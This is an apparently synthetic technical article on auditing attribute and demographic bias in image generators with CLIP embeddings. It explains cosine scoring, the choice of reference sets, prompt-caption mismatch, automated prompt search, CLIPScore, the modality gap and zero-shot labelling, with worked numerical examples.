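# Using CLIP embeddings to audit attribute bias in generated images

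## What CLIP measures and what an attribute audit asks

An attribute audit of an image generator compares the visible attributes of its pictures with those of a reference set, usually real photographs. It typically checks, for example, whether a generator trained on photographs of faces produces more long hair and fewer beards than the photographs contain. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (Kim, Kwon and Uh, 2024) introduces its method with this case, using two imagined generators trained on the same faces. One reproduces the mix of traits in the training photographs, while the other produces too much long hair and makeup and too few beards. The usual quality measures, such as Fréchet Inception Distance (a single number for how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones), rank the second generator lower but don't show why.

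A person could count how many images show each trait, but 50,000 photographs, 50,000 generated faces and twenty traits would require two million judgements. Auditors therefore usually use a model, often CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP places images and text in one vector space, where a program can compute how close a picture lies to a phrase such as "a person with a beard". The meaning of that closeness depends on how CLIP was trained.

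### Embeddings and CLIP's training

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image or a text. The individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name. The useful information is in how embeddings relate to one another. For example, a good image model gives two photographs of bearded men similar embeddings even if almost none of their pixels match.

CLIP has two encoders. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The encoders process their inputs separately and CLIP compares the outputs afterwards, a design that *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) calls a dual encoder. A final linear step brings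 both outputs to the same length so that they can be compared.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each, so that common subjects would not dominate. They first trained a model to predict captions word by word, but it learned slowly because the text that accompanies images varies so widely. They then tried the easier task of matching each caption in a batch to its image. This made learning four times as efficient as predicting an unordered set of caption words.

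One batch held 32,768 pairs. That allows about 1.07 billion pairings of an image with a caption, of which 32,768 are right. Training adjusts both encoders so that the right pairings become more similar and the wrong ones less so. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)
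$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The model also learns $t$, which sharpens the contrast between good and poor matches. The left-hand fraction scores image $i$ against every caption in the batch and gives its own caption's share of the total. The right-hand fraction scores caption $i$ against every image and gives its own image's share. The loss approaches zero as both shares approach 1.

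The formula only compares similarities within a batch, where a photograph should be more similar to its own caption than to the others. No term sets how similar a photograph of a beard should be to the word "beard". Training on a picture of a bearded man captioned "my brother at the lake" does little to make the encoders represent the beard. The procedure also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect. If a batch contains pictures of two bearded men and one is captioned "a man with a beard", that caption is treated as wrong for the other. So CLIP measures how well a text would serve as an image's caption, compared with other texts. An auditor who takes this as a measure of the amount of beard in the picture is making a further inference and has to justify it.

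### Cosine similarity

The measure of closeness in CLIP's space is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ it is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

$$
\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}
$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change the similarity.

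Suppose embeddings had three entries instead of several hundred. A portrait has the embedding (2, 1, 2), the phrase "a person with a beard" has (1, 2, 2), and the phrase "a person with long hair" has (2, −2, 1). Each embedding has length 3 because its squared entries sum to 9. For the portrait and the beard phrase, the products of matching entries sum to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of 8/9, or 0.89. For the long hair phrase, the products sum to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 and the cosine is 4/9, or 0.44, so the portrait is closer to the beard phrase.

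To label an image, CLIP turns such cosines into percentages as it does in the loss, by multiplying each one by $t$, exponentiating, and dividing by the total. For the same portrait, the beard gets 61 percent if $t$ is 1 and 99 percent if $t$ is 10. Radford and colleagues learned $t$ during training and capped it at 100, where a gap of 0.05 between two cosines means odds of about 148 to 1. The percentages add up to 100 even when neither phrase fits, so they rank the phrases offered but don't give the probability that the man has a beard. CLIPScore, the simplest attribute score, skips the percentages and multiplies the cosine by a constant, but this has its own problems.

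### The generators under audit

*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review, divides image generators into four families. The two that matter most for these audits are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN consists of two competing networks, one that turns random numbers into pictures and one that learns to tell those pictures from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. The other two families are variational autoencoders, which compress images into a code and learn to rebuild them, and autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) also describes flow matching, a newer method related to diffusion that learns a path from noise to image and needs fewer steps.

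A text-to-image generator uses a text encoder to steer the process towards the user's prompt. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this encoder is often CLIP itself, and describes it as the first place where bias can enter. If the encoder ties "doctor" mainly to men, it narrows the possible results before image generation starts. This is a problem for an audit with CLIP because the same association can affect both the image and the label the auditor gives it.

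The appropriate comparison for an audit also depends on whether the generator takes a prompt. Many face generators take no prompt and train on a fixed collection, such as FFHQ, a widely used set of face photographs. The obvious comparison is with that collection. A text-to-image generator has no such obvious reference, because its output depends on what the auditor types.

### Four questions called "bias"

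*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian et al., 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that they defined bias in different ways. Of these papers, 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those dealt with gender and occupation. Smith and colleagues add that researchers often conflate bias, which is a measured disparity, with fairness, which is a chosen standard. Even when "bias" means only a measured disparity, the word covers at least four different questions.

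The question about beards and long hair is whether the generated images depart from a reference set. Kim and colleagues give the example of a generator that makes three dogs for every cat after training on equal numbers of each. This counts as a departure even if it wrongs no one, and the attribute can be anything visible, including fur colour.

An auditor can also check whether groups have unequal shares of the images, which requires a target. Two common targets are equal shares, regardless of real-world proportions, and the real proportions themselves, taken for instance from census or labour statistics. The choice of target can greatly change the measured gap. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10 percent women, compared with 25 percent in the training images. That is about 15 points below the training data and 40 points below parity. They also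 cite an audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percent of United States workforce figures.

Stereotyped associations link groups of people with particular activities, objects or roles. Smith and colleagues report one study in which the prompt "a person stealing", which names no race, produced dark-skinned faces. Wan and colleagues list work on ties and handbags, and on whether images of men lie closer to "science" and images of women closer to "art". Such associations can exist even when each group appears equally often. For example, a hundred hospital portraits could show fifty women and fifty men, with every woman a nurse and every man a doctor.

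Finally, images of one group may be less faithful to the prompt than images of another, or more often show distorted bodies. Few studies examine this gap in quality. Smith and colleagues complain that those that do tend to assume the gap should be zero, without stating how large a gap could arise by chance.

### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with the choice of images. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, and collected 100 images per prompt from each of three generators, 45,000 in all. Every prompt requested a photorealistic, ID-style portrait of one person with a neutral expression. This made the faces easier to classify, but it limits the results to ID-style portraits, and the images can't show whether the generators depict some groups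 smiling more often than others. The auditor also chooses the reference images or figures and the list of attributes, and the audit can't find an excess of earrings if earrings aren't on the list.

The next step is scoring, in which a program gives each image a number or a label for each attribute. Errors can come from the wording of the phrase, from things CLIP perceives badly, such as counting, and from the social biases it absorbed from its training data. The choice of encoder also matters. Kim and colleagues audited one face generator, ProjectedGAN, with eleven CLIP-like encoders that differed in size, architecture or training data. The generated images' overall divergence from the real photographs ranged from 13.6 to 36.3, depending on the encoder. Kim and colleagues rightly stress that some attributes, such as women, children and makeup, repeatedly come up as badly matched. But beards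 are among the three worst attributes for only two of the eleven encoders, both trained on the same web collection, so a finding about a single attribute may depend on the encoder.

The auditor then compares the two sets of scores. This comparison can be unreliable when the samples are small. Kim and colleagues found that their measures became stable only above 50,000 images. The comparison can also be wrong if CLIP makes more mistakes on one set than on the other, and adding images does not fix this. Suppose 30 percent of the faces in both sets have beards. If CLIP misses one beard in five in each set, it finds beards on 24 percent of the faces in both, and the comparison is correct even though both figures are too low. If it misses one in five in the photographs but one in three in the generated faces, it finds 24 and 20 percent, and the auditor wrongly concludes that beards are less common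 in the generated faces.

Which generator is most biased depends on the measure. In the audit by Mucher and colleagues, Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented people whom the classifier labelled white more than the other two generators did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo diverged most from the census overall but produced the widest range of skin tones. Mucher and colleagues decline to define an unbiased generator. Comparing the images with a reference set does not settle the matter either. Kim and colleagues warn that if the training photographs are biased, their measures favour a generator that copies the bias.

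### Why auditors chose CLIP

Before CLIP, scoring an attribute usually meant training a classifier on images that people had labelled for it. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has labels for 40 facial attributes, and an auditor who wanted to score a different one had to label images first. With CLIP, the auditor only has to name the attribute. Radford and colleagues tested this approach on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Given only the class names, CLIP labelled 76.2 percent of the images correctly, matching an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Putting each name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, an early sign that wording affects CLIP's results.

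Auditors quickly adopted this method. Eight of the papers in the survey by Wan and colleagues used CLIP this way to label the people in generated images, and a few others compared the images' embeddings with those of labeled pictures.

CLIP also needs relatively little computation. Because its encoders work separately, a program computes each image's embedding once and reuses it for every phrase. Scoring 50,000 images for twenty attributes gives a million scores from 50,020 encoder runs. The alternative is a larger model that answers questions about a picture. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own CLIP-based attribute score needs about 20 billion arithmetic operations per run, while five question-answering methods needed between 107 billion and 4.4 trillion. The larger models do reason better about how the parts of a scene fit together. Mucher and colleagues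 combined the two approaches, using a multimodal model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assign racial labels and embeddings from CLIP and a face model to measure how alike the images within each group were.

The original CLIP is no longer the best encoder of its kind. Zhai and colleagues' SigLIP classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, and SigLIP 2 adds training tasks that improve how well it captures local detail, according to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026). *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image encoders by how well they work inside larger models. A version of SigLIP 2 comes first with an average of 55.0, and OpenAI's CLIP ranks no higher than 25th, with 49.8. The tests mostly involve answering questions about pictures and describing them, so they do not show how much worse CLIP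 would be at scoring beards. Lu and colleagues used CLIP to keep their results comparable with earlier measures, and they name SigLIP among the encoders to try next.

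## Choosing the images, the reference set and the attributes

Before running CLIP, an auditor chooses which prompts to give the generator, what to compare the generated images with and which attributes to look for, and a better encoder can't make up for poor choices.

### The reference set

Suppose women make up 30 percent of the people shown doing a certain job in an image generator's training data and 45 percent of the people who do it in real life. The generator shows a woman 20 percent of the time when asked for a picture of someone in that job. Its developer then adjusts it until the share is 40 percent. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

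| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap when 20% of generated images show women | Gap when 40% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30% | −10 | +10 |
| Employment figures | 45% | −25 | −5 |
| Equal shares | 50% | −30 | −10 |

At 20 percent, the generator shows too few women compared with any of the three references, but the shortfall against equal shares is three times the shortfall against the training data. At 40 percent, it shows too many women compared with its training data and too few compared with the workforce. An auditor who tolerates a gap of five points would pass the adjusted generator on the employment figures and fail it on the other two references.

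Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, separate the generator's part in such a gap from that of its data. They define the bias of an attribute as its share in a set of images minus its share in an ideal reference:

$$
B^{\text{gen}} = P^{\text{gen}} - P^{\text{ideal}}, \qquad B^{\text{data}} = P^{\text{data}} - P^{\text{ideal}}
$$

Subtracting the training data's original bias from the generator's removes the ideal share and leaves $P^{\text{gen}} - P^{\text{data}}$. If the employment figures are the ideal, the generator's original bias is −25 points and its training data's is −15, so the generator added 10 points to a shortfall it inherited. If equal shares are the ideal, the inherited part is 20 points and the generator's part is still 10. The comparison with the training data therefore doesn't depend on which share is fair, so it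 can't settle that dispute. Zhang and colleagues also drop the sign of the difference, so on their measure 20 percent and 40 percent would be equally large shifts from the training data's 30 percent. An auditor should keep the sign to show whether the generator lowered or raised the share.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own generators, which take no prompts, on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. Both datasets come with attribute labels, so the reference shares were known. The diffusion models reproduced most of these shares closely. For attributes with a fairly clear yes-or-no answer, the average shift in an attribute's share fell as low as 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, it never fell below 3.25 and 4.73 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier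 that labelled the images. An attribute such as hair length has no natural cut-off, so many images lie close to the classifier's cut-off, and a slight change in the images moves many of them across it.

When generated images are compared with the training data, a generator can score well by copying the biases that Kim and colleagues warn about. Their measure, single-attribute divergence (SaD), records how far an attribute's scores differ from those of the training images. In one test, they gradually replaced a set of real faces with copies of the faces in the reference set, and SaD fell steadily to zero. If women made up 30 percent of the training images for an occupation, a generator that kept that share would do equally well on that attribute. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method. For the position of objects in a picture, they suggest replacing the training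 statistics with a target that the user chooses.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) point out in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* that training sets from the web are skewed because the internet shows some groups and regions more than others, caption writers bring their own stereotypes, and filtering can remove minorities. For example, the makers of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, dropped entities that appeared fewer than 100 times. Such collections also lose images over time. CC3M consists of links, many of them now dead, and Chen and colleagues could retrieve only 2,772,289 images.

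If the developer keeps the training data secret, the auditor can instead use a balanced face dataset such as FairFace, which has similar numbers of photographs from seven racial groups. CLIP can score these photographs in the same way as the generated images. But FairFace's makers chose its proportions, which don't represent any real population, and a cropped face rarely shows a person's occupation. For the invented occupation, comparing against a dataset with as many women as men is the same as using the equal-shares target. A balanced dataset is more useful for checking whether CLIP labels some groups less accurately than others.

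Labour statistics describe an actual population but contain no images, so CLIP's errors affect only one side of the comparison. Suppose CLIP labels one woman in ten as a man and makes no mistakes with men. If women make up 20 percent of the people in the generated images and 30 percent in the training images, CLIP will measure 18 and 27 percent. The measured gap is 9 points instead of 10, because most of the error cancels. If women make up 45 percent of the workforce, the gap between the generated images and the employment figures grows from 25 points to 27, because the employment figures have no matching error. An auditor who uses labour statistics also has to choose a country and a year.

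A target of equal shares requires no data, which may explain its popularity. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, mainly use this target for two genders and three racial groups, and test it on six occupations, from nurse to taxi driver. An equal share is a third with their three racial groups but a quarter in another recent audit with four, so even this simple target depends on how the auditor divides people up.

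Smith and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that studies comparing embeddings usually adopt parity "without a well-justified target". They criticise the whole field on similar grounds, including studies that aim to match real-world statistics. Either target involves a value judgement, and a generator can produce a 50/50 split and still serve one group badly. Smith and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose a target and what they give up by choosing it. They would also require anyone who claims that a generator is fair to state a tolerance, but not anyone who only describes its output.

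The choice of reference set should depend on the claim. Training data is the right reference for a claim that the generator distorts what it learned, and employment figures are right for a claim that its pictures misrepresent who does a job. Equal shares suit a claim about what users ought to see, which needs separate justification. Reporting the gap between the generated images and each of the three references takes little extra work, since the auditor has to score the generated images only once.

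### Matching prompts to captions

Comparing a text-to-image generator with its training data requires deciding which training images correspond to each prompt. The previous section's figures for engineers, about 10 percent women in the generated images and 25 percent in the training images, come from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024). Seshadri and colleagues selected training images by caption keywords, labeled gender with CLIP's zero-shot classification, and compared the share of women with that in images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify the bias in its training data considerably, but they traced most of the apparent amplification to differences between the training captions and their own prompts. For example, captions often state a person's gender, which the prompts did not.

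An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a training set has 120 images of engineers and 30 of them show women, which gives the 25 percent. Twenty of those 30 have the caption "female engineer". The other ten have the caption "engineer", as do all 90 images of men. A generator that learned this perfectly would produce women in 10 percent of its images for the prompt "engineer". That is 15 percentage points below the share of women in all 120 images, but equal to their share in the hundred images whose caption matches the prompt.

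The same reasoning works for any mixture of texts. Let $p(y)$ be the proportion of training captions with text $y$, and $q(y)$ the proportion of audit prompts with that text. Let $r(y)$ and $g(y)$ be the shares of women in the training images and the generated images for that text. The gap between the two sets of images is then

$$
\sum_y q(y)\,g(y)-\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,[g(y)-r(y)]+\sum_y [q(y)-p(y)]\,r(y)
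$$

The first sum on the right is the change due to the generator when the text stays the same. The second comes entirely from the mismatch between prompts and captions, and it accounts for all 15 points in the example. If the auditor uses the captions as prompts, $q$ equals $p$ and the second sum is zero.

Chen and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the original caption of every CC3M image they could retrieve. Kim and colleagues generated 30,000 images from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The method works with any captioned collection, including one that the generator wasn't trained on. But if a caption says "a man on a horse", it already specifies the gender, so the audit only tests whether the generator follows instructions. To learn what a generator does by default, the auditor should keep only the captions that don't mention the attribute.

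Finding the right training images is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues warn that searching captions for keywords may miss relevant images, such as a picture of an engineer whose caption gives only her name. They cite another study that selected training images by their similarity to the prompt and did find amplification. If CLIP measures that similarity, however, its own bias can skew the reference set. An encoder that associates "engineer" with men will tend to retrieve men, which lowers the share of women in the reference set and makes the generator look less biased than it is.

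Seshadri and colleagues' correction for mismatched texts weakened the claim that the generator greatly exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data. The output can still do harm, because someone who types "engineer" still gets men in nine out of ten pictures.

Even with well-chosen prompts, an average can hide large differences between them. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a hand-written set of occupation prompts and found 53 percent men overall. The overall share was close to even because the set mixes occupations that the generator shows mostly as men with others that it shows mostly as women. Shares can change even between synonymous prompts. Auditors should report results for each prompt as well as the average.

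Kim, Kim and Baik leave pictures without a detectable face out of their fairness measures. This skews the results if the detector fails more often for some groups than for others. For example, if 20 of 100 pictures show women and 80 show men, and the detector misses half of the women's faces and none of the men's, the measured share of women falls from 20 percent to 11.

### Searching for revealing prompts

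Fixed prompts can only reveal the biases their authors thought to test. Plitsis and colleagues automated the search for others. A language model writes a prompt word by word, with instructions not to mention gender or race. At each step the program proposes several continuations and estimates how strongly each would push the images towards a chosen group. For this estimate it uses simple classifiers that read the generator's internal activations. The search looks for the prompt $s$ that maximises

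$$
\log P(s)+\lambda\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(A=a\mid i,s)\right)
$$

$P(s)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt, and including it keeps the text natural. $P(A=a\mid i,s)$ is the estimated probability that trial image $i$ shows the target group $a$, averaged over $K$ trials. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to bias and less to natural wording.

With $\lambda$ at 100, prompts from the search for men produced 91 percent men, compared with 69 percent for prompts that the language model wrote without this guidance. The search for women raised the share of women from 27 to 66 percent. Plitsis and colleagues also tested a version of the generator that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias. It produced 49 percent men on the hand-written prompts but 76 percent on prompts found by the search. This is strong evidence that the debiasing worked mainly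 on prompts like those used to develop it.

Small additions to a prompt had large effects. The prompt "artist" gave 58 percent men, and adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79 percent. With "ethereally beautiful", 84 percent of the images showed women. Plitsis and colleagues removed prompts that revealed the gender, about one in six at this setting, but some of the prompts are still less neutral than they should be. One of their printed examples describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being".

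The search looks for extremes, so these percentages don't estimate how often users see biased images. For engineers, it found prompts that gave 84 percent men and others that gave 68 percent women, from the same generator. Suppose users write a thousand prompts equally often, of which 900 give 50 percent men and 100 give 90 percent. On average, 54 percent of the people users see are men, but a successful search would find the prompts that give 90 percent. To estimate prevalence, an auditor would need a sample of the prompts people actually type. Prompt search is better suited to proving that a bias exists, or that a repair is incomplete. It also needs access to the generator's internal activations, which outside auditors of commercial systems usually lack.

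### The list of attributes

Most audits of text-to-image generators begin with a list that the researchers wrote themselves. This is sensible when the question is already clear, such as whether a generator shows female doctors, but the list covers little beyond what the researchers consider important. Of the 36 papers in the survey by Wan and colleagues, only six covered more than two genders, and only six covered bias related to culture or geography.

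Another option is to borrow the labels of an existing dataset. Kim and colleagues based their main list for faces on CelebA's labels and chose 20 attributes, including makeup, earrings, grey hair and a double chin. Such labels are very useful because an auditor can check CLIP's scores against them. But CelebA's 40 labels do not include race, headscarves or wheelchairs, so an audit that uses only those labels cannot cover these attributes. Some of the labels, such as "attractive", are also subjective.

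A captioning model, which describes images in words, can draw up the list of attributes. Kim and colleagues ran one called BLIP on the training photographs and kept the most frequent phrases. For faces, the top 20 included "suit", "microphone", "cell phone" and "blue shirt", which are missing from the CelebA labels. They also included "person" and "picture", which hardly distinguish one portrait from another. Makeup, one of the worst-matched attributes in their other audits, was absent even from the top 40. Ranking by frequency also removes rare traits, which may be the ones that a generator drops. And because the phrases come only from the training photographs, the list can't include anything that appears only in the generated images.

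Kim and colleagues also repeatedly asked GPT, OpenAI's language model, for 50 visual adjectives that help tell faces apart, and kept the most frequent answers. These included details that a captioner would probably overlook, such as "freckled", "hooded eyes" and "soul patch". Yet even the list of 40 lacked "man", "woman", "child", "smile" and "makeup", perhaps because they had asked for features that distinguish individuals. Other systems use a language model to propose possible biases instead. Plitsis and colleagues describe two of these, OpenBias and GELDA, which then check the images for those biases with a question-answering model. Such systems can cover attributes that no dataset labels, but only those the language model proposes.

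Kim and colleagues argue that it makes little difference where the attribute list comes from, since the BLIP phrases and the CelebA labels gave similar results for eight face generators. ProjectedGAN came last with both. The two best generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, changed places, but by margins small enough to be chance. A larger reversal, between two settings of a diffusion model, may be a misprint, because the results agree much better if we assume that three columns were printed in the wrong order. So the broad ranking seems fairly robust, at least for faces. But the main reason to use attributes is to diagnose what a generator gets wrong, and the missing makeup shows that this diagnosis is less robust.

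The average score also depends on which attributes are on the list. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, SaD fell from 37.9 to 24.4 when Kim and colleagues went from the 20 most common caption words to the 30 most common. Even if the ten added words had matched perfectly, the average would have fallen only to 25.3, so the divergences of the first 20 words must have shrunk too. This is probably because Heterogeneous CLIPScore, the method behind these figures, measures each attribute relative to the average of all the attribute texts, so a longer list changes every score. Lu and colleagues found that removing a single attribute can change the results drastically. Averages from audits with different lists are therefore not comparable, and an auditor who picks the list after seeing the scores can make a generator look better or worse. It is safer to fix a core list in advance and report any later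 additions separately.

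## Turning similarity into an attribute score

The auditor needs a score for how strongly each image shows each attribute. The obvious candidate is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the attribute phrase. This similarity also depends on factors unrelated to the attribute, and most of the methods below try to remove their effect.

### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade machine-written captions without needing human captions for comparison. For an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$, their score is

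$$
\text{CLIPScore}(x,t)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(x,t),\,0)
$$

CLIPScore reports no negative cosines and most values between 0 and about 0.4, so it multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1. Kim et al. and Lu et al. multiply by 100 instead. Neither constant changes the order of the images, but a cosine of 0.28 becomes 0.7 in CLIPScore and 28 in the other two papers, so their scores can't be compared directly.

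There is good evidence that CLIPScore works for grading captions. It had a rank correlation of 0.51 with 17,000 expert ratings, compared with 0.45 for SPICE, an older measure that needs human-written captions. In another test, each image came with its true caption and a copy with one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle". CLIPScore was higher for the true caption 87 percent of the time.

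The wrong-noun test compares two texts for one image. An attribute audit compares thousands of images for one phrase, which is harder because some images score higher than others on almost any phrase. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) measured the cosine similarity between face images and neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person". The similarity differed from face to face, probably because of background, hairstyle and face shape. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that CLIP's scores vary with race and gender in images that are otherwise matched.

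Suppose a bearded man's portrait has a cosine of 0.25 with "a person with a beard" and 0.22 with "a person", while a clean-shaven man's portrait has 0.26 and 0.27. CLIPScore would rate the clean-shaven man as slightly more bearded. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* corrects for this by subtracting the neutral cosine from the attribute cosine, which gives the bearded man 0.03 and the clean-shaven man −0.01. The correction requires one extra text embedding, and it narrowed the paper's score distributions.

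### The modality gap

One might expect a photograph and a perfect caption for it to have a cosine close to 1. They usually stay below 0.4 because CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of its space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, called this the modality gap. They took 5,000 pictures with captions from COCO, averaged the image embeddings $x_i$ and the text embeddings $y_i$ separately, and subtracted one average from the other:

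$$
\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i,\qquad \lVert\Delta\rVert=0.82
$$

Every embedding here has length 1, so the distance could be at most 2. Embeddings of the same kind are also close together. Two pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in CLIP's image encoder, and two captions averaged 0.51 in its text encoder. Two unrelated photographs therefore typically have a higher cosine similarity than a photograph and its own caption.

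Liang and colleagues give two causes for the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. First, a neural network's outputs fall in a narrow cone even before training, and the cone's direction depends on the network's random initial weights. CLIP has two encoders, so it starts with two cones. Second, training keeps the cones apart. When the researchers moved the trained image and text embeddings towards each other, CLIP's loss went up. They also trained a model that started with almost no gap (0.04) and ended with a gap of 0.75.

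Other researchers disagree about the causes of the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that eliminates the known factors, including the separate cones, and still ends with a gap, which points to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations, including insufficient training and flawed training data. An auditor has to deal with the gap whatever its cause. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as pronounced in models like CLIP.

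Closing the gap is not a reliable fix. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that narrowing it after training can make CLIP perform worse. Liang and colleagues tried different gap sizes on several classification tasks and found that whether a smaller or larger gap helped depended on the task. Accuracy rose from 54.1 to 56.5 percent on satellite pictures with a smaller gap, and from 90.1 to 90.8 percent on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a larger one.

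To find out what the gap does to an attribute score, it helps to split each embedding into the average for its kind and a remainder. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average image embedding and $x'$ what remains of a particular image once the average is gone, so that $x=\bar{x}+x'$. Likewise, let $t=\bar{t}+t'$ for a phrase. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine is then

$$
x\cdot t=\bar{x}\cdot\bar{t}+\bar{x}\cdot t'+x'\cdot\bar{t}+x'\cdot t'
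$$

The term $\bar{x}\cdot\bar{t}$ is the same for every image and phrase, and $\bar{x}\cdot t'$ depends only on the phrase, so neither can change the order of the images for a given attribute. The term $x'\cdot\bar{t}$ depends only on the image, so it raises some images' scores on every attribute, as with the clean-shaven man. An auditor needs $x'\cdot t'$, the only term that depends on how well a particular image matches a particular phrase.

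If $n$ is the embedding of the neutral prompt "a person", then $x\cdot t - x\cdot n = x\cdot(t-n)$. The neutral prompt works because the average text embedding cancels out of $t-n$, which removes its unwanted contribution to the score.

### Zero-shot classification

Zero-shot classification cancels the same term by comparing several phrases for one image. It uses the percentages that CLIP computes from its cosines, a calculation known as softmax. With two phrases $t_1$ and $t_2$ and a multiplier of 100, the share of the first is

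$$
p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,x\cdot(t_1-t_2)}}
$$

so anything that raises both cosines equally has no effect.

The phrases need careful wording. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" could mean an athlete or a breed of dog, and they got better results on pet photographs by adding "a type of pet". They also averaged the text embeddings of many sentences about the same thing, such as "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}". Averaging 80 such sentences raised accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 percentage points over a single default sentence. This adds almost no computation, so auditors have little reason not to do it.

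Softmax works well when exactly one of the phrases must be true. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested CLIP on 1,832 faces generated from prompts that stated the race and gender of everyone in the picture. CLIP's labels matched the prompt for 95.3 percent of the faces on race and 99.9 percent on gender. FairFace, a classifier trained for this purpose, did about as well, matching 95.7 percent on race and 99.7 percent on gender. But these faces are easy cases, because a generator given the words "three Black women" tends to produce faces that fit them clearly.

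FairFace also put 2.5 percent of the faces into a category outside the four under test, such as Middle Eastern. CLIP could only assign one of the four phrases it was given, so its label for an ambiguous face looks more certain than it should.

The forced choice is worse for attributes that can occur together. Suppose a man with a beard and glasses has a cosine of 0.27 with the phrase for each, and 0.22 with "a person with a hat". Softmax gives him about 50 percent for the beard and 50 percent for the glasses. If he takes the glasses off and the cosine for glasses falls to 0.22, his share for the beard rises to 99 percent, even though the beard hasn't changed. An audit based on these shares would score the beard higher in the second picture, and a generator that produced too many glasses would appear to produce too few beards.

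The simplest solution is to give each attribute its own pair of phrases, so that an image's similarity to a phrase describing a beard is compared only with its similarity to one describing the absence of a beard. Gender and age have natural opposites to use in these pairs, but many other attributes have no common word for their absence, and CLIP is known to handle "without" and "not" poorly.

### Image anchors

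An auditor can also define an attribute with pictures. For a group $g$, the program averages the embeddings of $m$ photographs that people have labelled as showing it, and uses the average, or anchor, in place of a text embedding:

$$
a_g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i^{(g)},\qquad \text{label}(x)=\arg\max_g\,\cos(x,a_g)
$$

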